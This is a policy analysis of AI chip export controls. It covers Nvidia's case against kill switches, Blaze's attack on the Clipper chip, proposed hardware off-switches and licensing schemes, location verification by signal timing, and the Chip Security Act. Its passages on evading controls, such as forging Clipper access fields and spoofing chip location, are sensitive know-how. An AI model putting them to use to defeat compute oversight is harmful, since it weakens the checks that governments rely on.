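Three months earlier, Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, was planning a bill on smuggled chips. The bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from booting. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

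On 15 May 2025 Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House. The bill, which Foster cosponsors, aims to verify where advanced chips are. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

Chinese officials were following this. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden ways into a device that bypass its owner's control. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20, the chip the US government had just let Nvidia sell in China again.

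*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) translates the regulator's notice, which refers to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. According to the notice, unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The notice identifies no flaw in the H20. The regulator seems to have treated a proposal for future chips as grounds for suspecting chips already on sale.

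The main danger to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American memory chipmaker, failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and any fines that followed would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a tiny amount for a company of Nvidia's size.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. Reber went further in his post, writing that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was mainly answering Beijing with "do not" and addressing Washington with "should not". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* also treated the post as a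 reply to both.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reject kill switches. It could hardly persuade Chinese buyers that its chips had no remote shutdown while Congress was considering whether to require one.

### Nvidia's argument

Reber first points out that GPUs are used in systems such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Disabling the wrong chip could hurt people, so he thinks chips shouldn't have kill switches.

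His main technical objection is that a kill switch is a single point of failure. Security engineers normally practise "defense in depth", layering several safeguards so that the failure of one doesn't expose the whole system. But with a universal shutdown command, anyone who steals the key that authorises it, or finds a bug in the circuit that checks the key, could disable every chip that obeys the command.

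He then argues that attackers would look for this weakness, and calls built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares them to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. Companies and governments rushed to fix those flaws, so it would be odd to install one deliberately. A flaw wired into a chip is also harder to repair than one in software.

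The third objection is commercial and political. Foreign customers would trust American technology less if they knew or suspected that someone in America could turn it off.

Reber also addresses the counterexample of phones, which have "find my phone" and remote wipe features that few people object to. He replies that these are optional software features the user controls, whereas a hardware kill switch would be permanent and out of the user's control. He likens it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

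This is a good case against a hidden shutdown in every GPU, but a weaker one against the bill Congress was considering, the Chip Security Act. The bill covers data-centre GPUs and leaves out consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of Reber's examples, such as game consoles and casino machines, therefore have little to do with the bill.

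### What Matt Blaze found in the Clipper chip

Reber's historical evidence is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip offered strong encryption for telephone calls but left the police a way to listen in.

The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Clipper chip's cipher. Each call had its own 80-bit key. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. Two government agencies each held half of that second key. Police who had intercepted a call would read the serial number, get both halves from the agencies, and combine them to decrypt the call's key.

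Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T, the only company that ever made a full product based on the system. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls asking what stopped people from using the strong cipher without sending a usable access field.

A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. But it couldn't check the encrypted key inside, because it didn't have the other chip's secret. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the call's key. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, so a user could generate fake fields until the chip accepted one, after about 65,536 tries. The cipher would then fully protect the call, and the police would recover nothing useful. Blaze worked this out on a card the NSA had given him, and the agency gave him permission to publish.

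NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in June 1994 in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze's own remarks that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a phone call and that his methods did not let an attacker read anyone's encrypted traffic. It added that criminals would more likely use different encryption.

So Clipper is a slightly awkward example for Nvidia. Reber presents it as a case of built-in access creating weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and critics at the time did worry about how the government would protect its database of keys. But Blaze's attack didn't involve the database. He showed that the people the control was supposed to constrain could escape it. The equivalent flaw in a GPU would let a smuggler keep a chip running after someone had ordered it to stop, but it wouldn't let a hacker shut down a hospital.

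A criminal in 1993 could avoid the Clipper chip by encrypting calls in plenty of other ways, but a laboratory that wants thousands of frontier-class accelerators has few alternatives to the big American suppliers. A flawed control on chips might therefore still catch some people, though Clipper probably would not have.

### Four controls that Nvidia treats as one

Reber uses "backdoor" and "kill switch" interchangeably. The debate involves at least four different controls, and his objections apply much better to some than to others.

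| Control | Single point of failure? | Useful to attackers? | Costs trust? | Outside the owner's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes, once anyone suspects it | Yes |
| Disclosed remote shutdown | Yes, if one party holds the key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence that the chip must renew | Yes, if one party issues it | Yes, but differently | Yes | Yes |
| Location report that disables nothing | No | Slightly | Somewhat | Depends on who runs it |

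Reber's criticisms of secret backdoors are all fair, but Foster and the researchers don't want secrecy. Foster announced his plan to a news agency, and the researchers publish their designs.

Disclosing a remote shutdown removes the deceit and lets outside experts test the design, but it doesn't address the risk of a stolen key. It may also make the trust problem worse, because every buyer would know about the switch from the first day.

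Under a renewable licence, by contrast, a chip stops unless someone regularly authorises it to continue. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called offline licensing, in which each chip gets a fixed allowance of FLOP and counts the operations it performs. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows sharply until it receives a new one. An H100 doing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would use up an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. A central authority could then halt large training runs everywhere by declining to renew the allowances.

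A thief who steals the key to a remote shutdown can turn chips off, while one who steals the key that signs licences can keep chips running without permission, which defeats the control but doesn't harm honest customers. To harm them, an attacker would have to block renewals, perhaps by knocking the issuer offline until the current licences expire. Longer licences give customers more time to deal with such an attack, but they also give smugglers more time to use the chips.

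A location report is hardly a kill switch, because the chip keeps working wherever it is. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes software that locates a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal. Any software that communicates with the outside gives attackers slightly more to probe, but a false reading would lead to an inquiry rather than an outage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips produce trustworthy measurements of a job's size without exposing its data. These would give a supplier or regulator some information about training, which location alone can't provide.

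The Chip Security Act's supporters have tried to rule out kill switches. FDD Action, which backs the bill, reports in its *Action Alert* (2026) that by March 2026 the bill included a clause ensuring that the mechanisms it requires do not affect how chips function. The clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a kill switch. The Action Fund therefore overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Nvidia could still install one voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law.

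Politicians added to the confusion in 2026 when they began to use "kill switch" for a way of stopping AI models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train. This wouldn't require a special circuit in the chip. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, for instance by blocking network addresses or by disconnecting a chip or an entire data centre. If a laboratory in Texas is training something dangerous, the operator of the building can cut the power. A switch in the chip matters mainly when the operator won't cooperate and no friendly government can force it to.

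### Off-switches with more than one key

Some researchers who favour stronger controls have proposed designs that address the objection about single points of failure. The most detailed, in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator. Each block would disable a piece of logic the chip needs unless the block had a current authorisation. Anyone removing the control would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

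That protects the switch from being removed, but it doesn't stop whoever controls the switch from abusing it. To address this, Petrie suggests that several parties might have to agree before a chip can run. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a chip needs signatures from any three. A thief would have to steal three keys to forge an authorisation, and three governments would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If the chip needs all five signatures, forgery gets harder, but any one government can stop every chip. In general, with *n* key holders and *k* required signatures, forgery takes *k* keys and a shutdown takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. For a given *n*, raising *k* makes forgery harder and a shutdown easier, so the designers have to decide which kind of abuse they fear more.

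Other proposals are less drastic. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing chips by degrees, because many threats don't call for a full shutdown, which would also disrupt other work on the same machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such designs, includes a plan to limit communication between chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. This limit would not affect small jobs but would severely hinder frontier training, which needs fast links between chips. If the approved group is fixed at the factory, there is also no remote command to steal.

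The survey also mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock processor features after purchase. People evidently buy chips whose features depend on a licence, but paying to add a feature is much easier to accept than letting a foreign government decide whether the chip works.

Clipper supports a stronger reply to the security researchers than the one Reber drew from it. The government had disclosed Clipper's existence and split each key between two agencies, so the design was already public and jointly controlled. It still failed because its checksum was too short. Splitting a key doesn't protect the rest of the system, and a complicated control gives its designers more places to make a mistake. Defenders of the new designs can fairly reply that the NSA kept Clipper's workings classified, while theirs are open to criticism before anyone manufactures them.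 Most of these controls are still proposals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and make, and longer to replace the chips already in use.

The survey's main objection is that many states would refuse to let one authority hold the power to disable their chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling an "enormous transfer of power" to the United States. The Chinese summons supports this concern, since Beijing objected when American politicians were mostly discussing location checks rather than kill switches. The evidence is imperfect, because China also had its own reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei. Still, the loss of foreign trust is the best supported of Reber's objections.

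One possible answer is to give buyers something in return. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the United States allow more exports of chips with certified security mechanisms. A country that would otherwise get few American accelerators might accept some outside control to get more. China, which can get accelerators from Huawei, probably would not.

### The machines that make the chips

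Advocates of remote shutdown can point to an apparent precedent in chipmaking equipment. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and its customer TSMC could disable those machines if China invaded Taiwan (carried by the South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). According to the Bangkok Post's version of the story, ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely.

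The evidence is weaker than the coverage suggests. Every account relies on one Bloomberg report, which cited unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment publicly (insideHPC, 2024). Evertiq's *ASML* reports in a headline that the company declared it can disable its machines, but the company had not said this in public. No one outside these companies has shown how the shutdown would work.

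If the report is right, it weakens Reber's claim that such controls are "always a bad idea". ASML would have kept a way to disable machines worth more than €200 million each without driving away TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. But TSMC seems to have agreed to the plan. It wants the machines to stop if an invader seizes them, much as the owner of a stolen phone wants to wipe it, and Reber does not object to remote wipe. A GPU kill switch, by contrast, would have to work against the buyer, because in many smuggling cases the buyer is the smuggler or is working with one.

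Evertiq adds that ASML's machines need many technicians and would stop without them. ASML would therefore have leverage over its customers even if it could not shut the machines down remotely. Nvidia has less leverage, since its chips can run for years without a visit from the company, but its customers still want software updates, spare parts and a place in the queue for the next generation. Nvidia can withhold all of these without changing its chips.

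### What the refusal leaves open

Even if Reber is right about every kind of hardware shutdown, Nvidia would still have to decide whom to sell to and on what terms. It could check who owns a new cloud company before shipping it 100,000 chips, require its server makers to honour a "no sell" list, or bar buyers by contract from renting the chips to certain users. These measures wouldn't put a vulnerability in the hardware, and Reber doesn't argue against them in his post.

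If anything, rejecting hardware controls makes these other measures more important, because a seller that can't stop a chip after delivery has more reason to be careful beforehand. A critic of chip tracking, writing in Tech Policy Press, draws this conclusion and recommends smarter customer vetting, tighter oversight of resellers and better monitoring of clouds. Nvidia could have publicly committed to measures like these without contradicting Reber's post.

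Nvidia has since softened its position on chip tracking somewhat. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the Chip Security Act's measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's trade association had called the same measures "potentially infeasible" that March. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

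On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring service. In 2025 Reber had distinguished "find my phone" from a hardware backdoor partly because the phone feature is optional. Fleet Intelligence will not be optional for these customers, so Nvidia now accepts that a seller may make monitoring a condition of sale. Nvidia does not appear to have changed its mind about kill switches. The announcement gives Fleet Intelligence no power to disable a chip, and Huang did not mention kill switches in his written statement to the Senate three days later.

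## Can a chipmaker tell where its chips are, and should it have to?

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. People disagree mainly about whether such checks are reliable, what else they might reveal, and whether a seller should have to run them.

### Timing a signal

Data-centre accelerators don't carry satellite receivers, which would get a poor signal indoors. A chip's internet address is a weak guide to its location because its traffic can pass through another country. The leading proposal relies on the speed of light instead.

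A trusted server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the round trip took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away.

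Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Singapore, and a verifier uses a server there to time how long they take to reply. A reply that takes 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre, and probably longer because cables bend and routers add delays. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fibre, so a cautious verifier would leave some margin, but even at that speed a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

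A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive because a congested line inside Singapore can also take 30 milliseconds. A verifier can deal with this by repeating the challenge many times and keeping the shortest result. The test suits export enforcement quite well because someone hiding a chip in China needs it to seem closer to Singapore than it is, and any extra delay makes it seem further away.

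One server can place a chip within a circle on the map, and overlapping circles from several servers narrow the area. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times article. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay.

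That is more than enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. It isn't always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, a data-centre hub across a narrow strait, and it can't reliably separate two data centres in the same city. A timing check can show that a chip is not in China but can't confirm that the chip is still in the building it was ordered for.

### Proving which chip replied

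Timing shows only that some device is near the server. To show that the device is a particular GPU, the check needs attestation, a device's cryptographically signed statement about its identity and state.

In a typical design, each chip gets a private key during manufacture that is supposed to never leave the chip. The maker vouches for a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the private key can produce one. The random number in the challenge stops an owner from reusing an old reply.

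The chip can also sign a measurement of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The measurement is a short code calculated from the firmware, and any change to the firmware changes the code. The verifier compares this code with the one for the approved version. A mismatch means someone has altered the firmware or hasn't updated it.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, relies on attestation that only the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support, according to Voltgrid News. The H100, H200 and older chips are excluded. Those chips still matter, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on modified H100s. A tracking rule that relied on attestation would miss many of the chips already in use, though the gap should shrink as developers of frontier models move to newer hardware.

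A signature is also trustworthy only if the key used to make it stays secret. According to the same article, well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. A reseller with a forged invoice probably couldn't do this, but a government might. Location verification would therefore likely make ordinary smuggling harder and more expensive but offer little assurance against a determined state.

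### The right place with the wrong user

The most important limit is that even a perfectly accurate location check would not reveal who is renting a chip. Tim Scott's complaint about remote access, in Hendrix's transcript, illustrates the problem. Every chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia could pass the check, because the owner would be telling the truth about where it was.

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used to train. A map of large clusters might help a little by suggesting which operators to ask.

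A chip also has to be switched on and connected before it can reply to a server. A boxed chip, like many of Megaspeed's, can't reply, and neither can a stolen chip kept offline, so someone has to go and open the boxes to tell them apart.

Stolen chips are hard to detect because chips under repair also stop replying. Suppose that 1% of a fleet of 100,000 GPUs is off for repairs on an average day. Fifty stolen chips would go unnoticed among those 1,000 unless somebody tracked each serial number over time. A good tracking system therefore needs staff to follow up on missing replies as well as software to record them.

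### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it was building software that could indicate which country a GPU is in. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) describes an agent, a small program running in the background, that customers could choose to install. It also gathers readings on the health, integrity and inventory of a customer's GPUs. Customers see the results on a portal that Nvidia hosts. Blackwell chips were to get the software first.

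*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Nvidia was offering the service free and had released it as an open-source project. The company advertised it for viewing a fleet spread across the world, monitoring the condition of the machines, and checking cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the GPUs. Customers can use the open code to check what data the program sends out, but not what Nvidia does with that data afterwards.

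Fleet Intelligence can't switch a GPU off. Nvidia said at the launch that "there is no kill switch" and that no feature in its GPUs lets the company or anyone else disable one remotely. These descriptions also don't mention identifying the companies that rent the chips or inspecting what those companies run.

Readings about a machine's condition can still reveal something about how it is being used. Thousands of GPUs running at full capacity for two months are more likely to be training a model than answering the public's questions, since demand for answers rises and falls during the day. An operator could guess this from its own records, and perhaps Nvidia could too if it received detailed enough readings. But it would be a guess about the size of a job, and wouldn't show whether the resulting model was dangerous.

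Nvidia has changed how it describes the tool's purpose. In 2025 it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. A year later, Huang said in his written statement to the Senate that Nvidia had developed the technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

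### What the Chip Security Act would require

When members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said the technology to carry it out already existed. They have since given companies more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but quotes the text at length.

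The March version gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The original gave it 180 days. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible when the act becomes law.

That does not necessarily mean tracking chips electronically. The department could choose among several methods, including the three below. (A company attestation, in the bill's sense, is a declaration by a business, which is quite different from a statement signed by a chip.)

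| Method | Can it account for chips still in boxes? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | Yes | The owner can prepare if the date is predictable |
| Company attestation | Yes, if the company is honest and keeps good records | It relies on the word of the business under scrutiny |
| Location signal from the chip | No | It works only for chips that are switched on, connected and able to send it |

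The bill calls the audits "periodic", and Rehman objects that this doesn't mean random. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The objection is fair, and the Commerce Department could address it by writing short-notice visits into its rules.

The bill would also require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Evidence of tampering would also trigger a report, but companies would first get a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. This may be the most useful part of the bill, because owners could no longer ignore a chip that doesn't reply.

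Stronger mechanisms would come much later, if at all. Commerce would have two years to assess them and then up to two more to require them, so the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2030 even if Congress passes the act this month. The March version also lets Commerce decide whether to impose the requirement, changing the original's "shall" to "may".

The March version also lets Commerce log each advanced chip sent abroad, along with its location and end user. Rehman would make this log compulsory because it could later help verify an international AI treaty. The log is the closest the bill comes to tracking who uses the chips, but if officials list a cloud company as the end user, the log will omit that company's customers.

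### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade association that also represents AMD, doubted the bill's feasibility in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new" and "untested."

Rep. Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that "they never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

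Foster's account is easy to believe, though he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has described these conversations in public. Nvidia had demonstrated location software privately by December 2025, and within a year the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Whatever doubts its trade association had, Nvidia had already built much of what the bill's supporters wanted.

The association and Foster could both be right, because "feasible" can mean several things here. Nvidia can surely time a signal to a Blackwell chip in a cooperative data centre. It is much harder to do this for every chip that American makers export, including older chips and some whose owners are trying to deceive the verifier. The association also represents companies that have less experience with such software than Nvidia.

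Even so, the association's objection doesn't fit the March version of the bill very well. That version requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and inspections, which need no new technology, would qualify. The association has a stronger case when it calls the technology "untested", because nobody has yet published a test of location verification on a large fleet of chips whose owner was trying to cheat.

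The Chip Security Act had advanced quickly by early December 2026. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Elizabeth Warren backs all three, and said that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

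As of 5 December the act was not law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances are good. But its passage isn't certain, because Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the same annual bill a year earlier.

### Nvidia makes its tracker compulsory

Nvidia acted before the vote. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company that refused would lose a commercially useful status, but not necessarily its access to chips.

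The wider requirement of 30 November covers "non-US Neocloud providers", who will use the software to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Nvidia's release. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg described the changes as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

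The requirement is closer to a statement of intent, because the release gives no start date and no penalty for a neocloud that refuses. It also doesn't list the chips covered or specify whether BIS will receive location data outside an audit.

The figure of 100,000 GPUs is lower than the roughly 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Nvidia has not published the total number of its chips in use, so nobody outside the company can say what share the software covers, though it is certainly small.

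The requirement seems to exempt American neoclouds, though it isn't clear whether that includes their data centres abroad. It also seems to exempt the giant American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI compute, and foreign companies that buy servers for their own use. The last exemption could help smugglers, who can set up a shell company that claims to be a manufacturer or a university supplier as easily as one that claims to be a cloud company.

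Enforcement would also depend on the server makers, whom Nvidia may never have told about its Megaspeed ban. Unless Nvidia writes the new requirement into its contracts with them, a neocloud could buy its machines from a server maker that doesn't ask about Fleet Intelligence.

### Privacy, security, cost and trust

Tracking a chip raises fewer privacy concerns than tracking a phone, because a phone's location reveals where a person sleeps, while a large data centre's address is rarely secret. Commercial details are more sensitive. A neocloud might not want its supplier to know how many of its GPUs are idle, especially when negotiating the price of its next order. Nvidia could ease this worry by making the health readings optional and requiring only the chip's identity, approximate location and time of last reply, which are all an export check needs.

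The strength of the security objection depends on how a company sets up the system. Some operators keep sensitive machines off the internet, and a rule that forced them to connect would make those machines less safe. Inspections would suit these operators better, and the Chip Security Act would let Commerce choose that option. A central record of where the world's accelerators are would also interest spies and saboteurs, especially if it were complete. These risks are good reasons to limit the data and protect it well, but weaker reasons to collect none, since attestation also helps honest owners detect tampering with their machines.

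The software is free to customers and tracks expensive chips. Malaysian trade records list the GB300 chips that reached Megaspeed in November 2025 at about $45,000 each. The main burden on customers is staff time and delay. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was mainly complaining about the government's new licensing rules. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval to buy GPUs.

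Rudometkin's answer is only one reseller's view, but it suggests that some foreign customers care more about getting chips than about avoiding a tracker. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis made a similar argument to Congress in June 2026. They wrote that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The companies acknowledged that they develop location technology and would profit from the bill. Opponents, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, feared that the bill would reduce American companies' exports.

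Customers' trust would probably suffer most in China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected in July to the plan to put three export-control measures into the defence bill. But Nvidia has less to lose there than it did when it rejected kill switches in August 2025. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling licensed H200s there, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. Tracking neoclouds in Malaysia or India puts little of that revenue at risk.

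A neocloud in Paris or Mumbai might still reasonably resent having to prove where its GPUs are when its American competitors don't. Nvidia could point out that export law treats moving a chip from France to China differently from moving it between two American states. But smugglers have bought servers in the United States too, so Nvidia could answer the complaint better by applying the same rule to every large neocloud.

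On balance, these objections support a narrow system rather than none. It is reasonable to require Nvidia to know which country its newest chips are in, because it can find out cheaply and the alternative is the kind of paperwork that failed with Megaspeed. The case is weaker for older chips, which can't produce the same proof, and for detailed monitoring of what customers do.

There is also a good argument for putting the duty into law. If only Nvidia tracks its chips, customers who want to hide where their chips are can buy from AMD instead, as can honest customers who find the software a nuisance. A law would remove that disadvantage by binding every American chipmaker. It would also last, whereas Nvidia could quietly drop its own requirement once Congress loses interest. Nvidia has not publicly endorsed the Chip Security Act, though. In its November release, it supports a law to underpin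 the government's new rules on remote access to chips, but on smuggling it says only that it looks forward to working with Congress and the administration.

### Does the requirement contradict Nvidia's earlier statement?

Nvidia has announced Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs it, and it can't disable anything, so it is not a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware in the usual sense. Nvidia has been consistent on the central point of its August 2025 statement.

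Reber defended phone tracking on the grounds that the user controls it. A neocloud that has to run Fleet Intelligence to buy GPUs has less of that control, because it can still uninstall the software but may not get any more GPUs if it does. Nvidia has kept its promise about the hardware but given up part of the principle Reber used to defend that promise.

A location check probably has to be mandatory, because smugglers would decline an optional one. Attestation partly solves this problem, since a GPU's owner can refuse to answer but can't easily forge an answer. A refusal is then informative, provided that someone notices and acts on it, so the lack of penalties in Nvidia's announcement matters a great deal.

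Foster's next proposal would be harder for Nvidia to accept. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect, so a GPU without one would be useless for most large jobs. Nvidia could consistently support Fleet Intelligence and oppose that bill, because the bill would let someone other than the chip's owner withhold permission to use it.

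Nvidia has weakened one of the main arguments against voluntary commitments, that a seller loses its influence once the chips leave the warehouse. The company went from an optional tool to a stated condition of business in less than a year, before any law required it. It could do this because neoclouds want the next generation of chips and have few other places to get them. Foster said he had never asked Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Political pressure is the most likely explanation for the change, since the announcement came the day before Huang faced House investigators.

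Nvidia could use the same commercial leverage to ask a neocloud to check its tenants' identities, or to report any customer that rents more than a certain number of GPUs for several months. Fleet Intelligence wouldn't supply that information, but a contract could require it, and Nvidia could check the records during its site visits. Neoclouds might not comply, and Nvidia would have less influence over its largest customers, such as Google and Amazon, which design their own accelerators. Those companies' data centres also do much of the world's frontier training, and the November requirement doesn't apply to them.

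## What does the law already require of a company that sells AI chips?

American export law requires a company that sells AI chips to look into where the chips are and who is renting them. A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but it can't identify the renter. For some foreign customers, the chips' intended use also matters. AI safety laws apply to companies that build models rather than companies that sell chips. Someone harmed by a model could in theory sue the maker of the chips it was trained on, but recent Supreme Court decisions would make such a case hard to win.

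### Knowledge and red flags

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, can require a licence for a chip because of its destination country, the company receiving it, or how that company will use it. Rules on use, called end-use controls, can apply even when the country and the company are otherwise acceptable.

The regulations still apply after the first sale. They cover resale from one foreign country to another and a change of user or use within a foreign country. They also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Singapore, because American technology went into making them.

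End-use controls usually depend on what the seller knew. The regulations define "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS calls such avoidance "self-blinding", and its standard example is a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

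A red flag is a fact suggesting that an order isn't what it seems. BIS's general list includes a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a buyer who is vague about the use, and a freight company named as the final destination. On 13 May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added red flags specific to AI chips. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, these include a buyer with no legitimate need for large-scale computing chips and an address similar to one on a restricted list.

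Suppose an eight-month-old company in Kuala Lumpur orders 4,000 Blackwell GPUs through a server maker. Its office shares a floor with a blacklisted trading firm, its only known business is mobile games, and it won't name the data centre. These facts don't prove smuggling, but before shipping, the seller has to ask questions and get answers it has reason to believe, such as a lease and a contract for the roughly eight megawatts the machines would draw. If doubts remain, it should refuse the order or take the facts to BIS. Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days, which left little time for such an inquiry.

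BIS's general guidance lets a seller take the customer's word when there is no red flag, but BIS expects more of companies that sell AI chips. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the May 2025 guidance advises them to check where buyers and their ultimate parents are headquartered, and to look harder at any data centre able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. A company that skips such checks may face heavier penalties if something goes wrong, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*.

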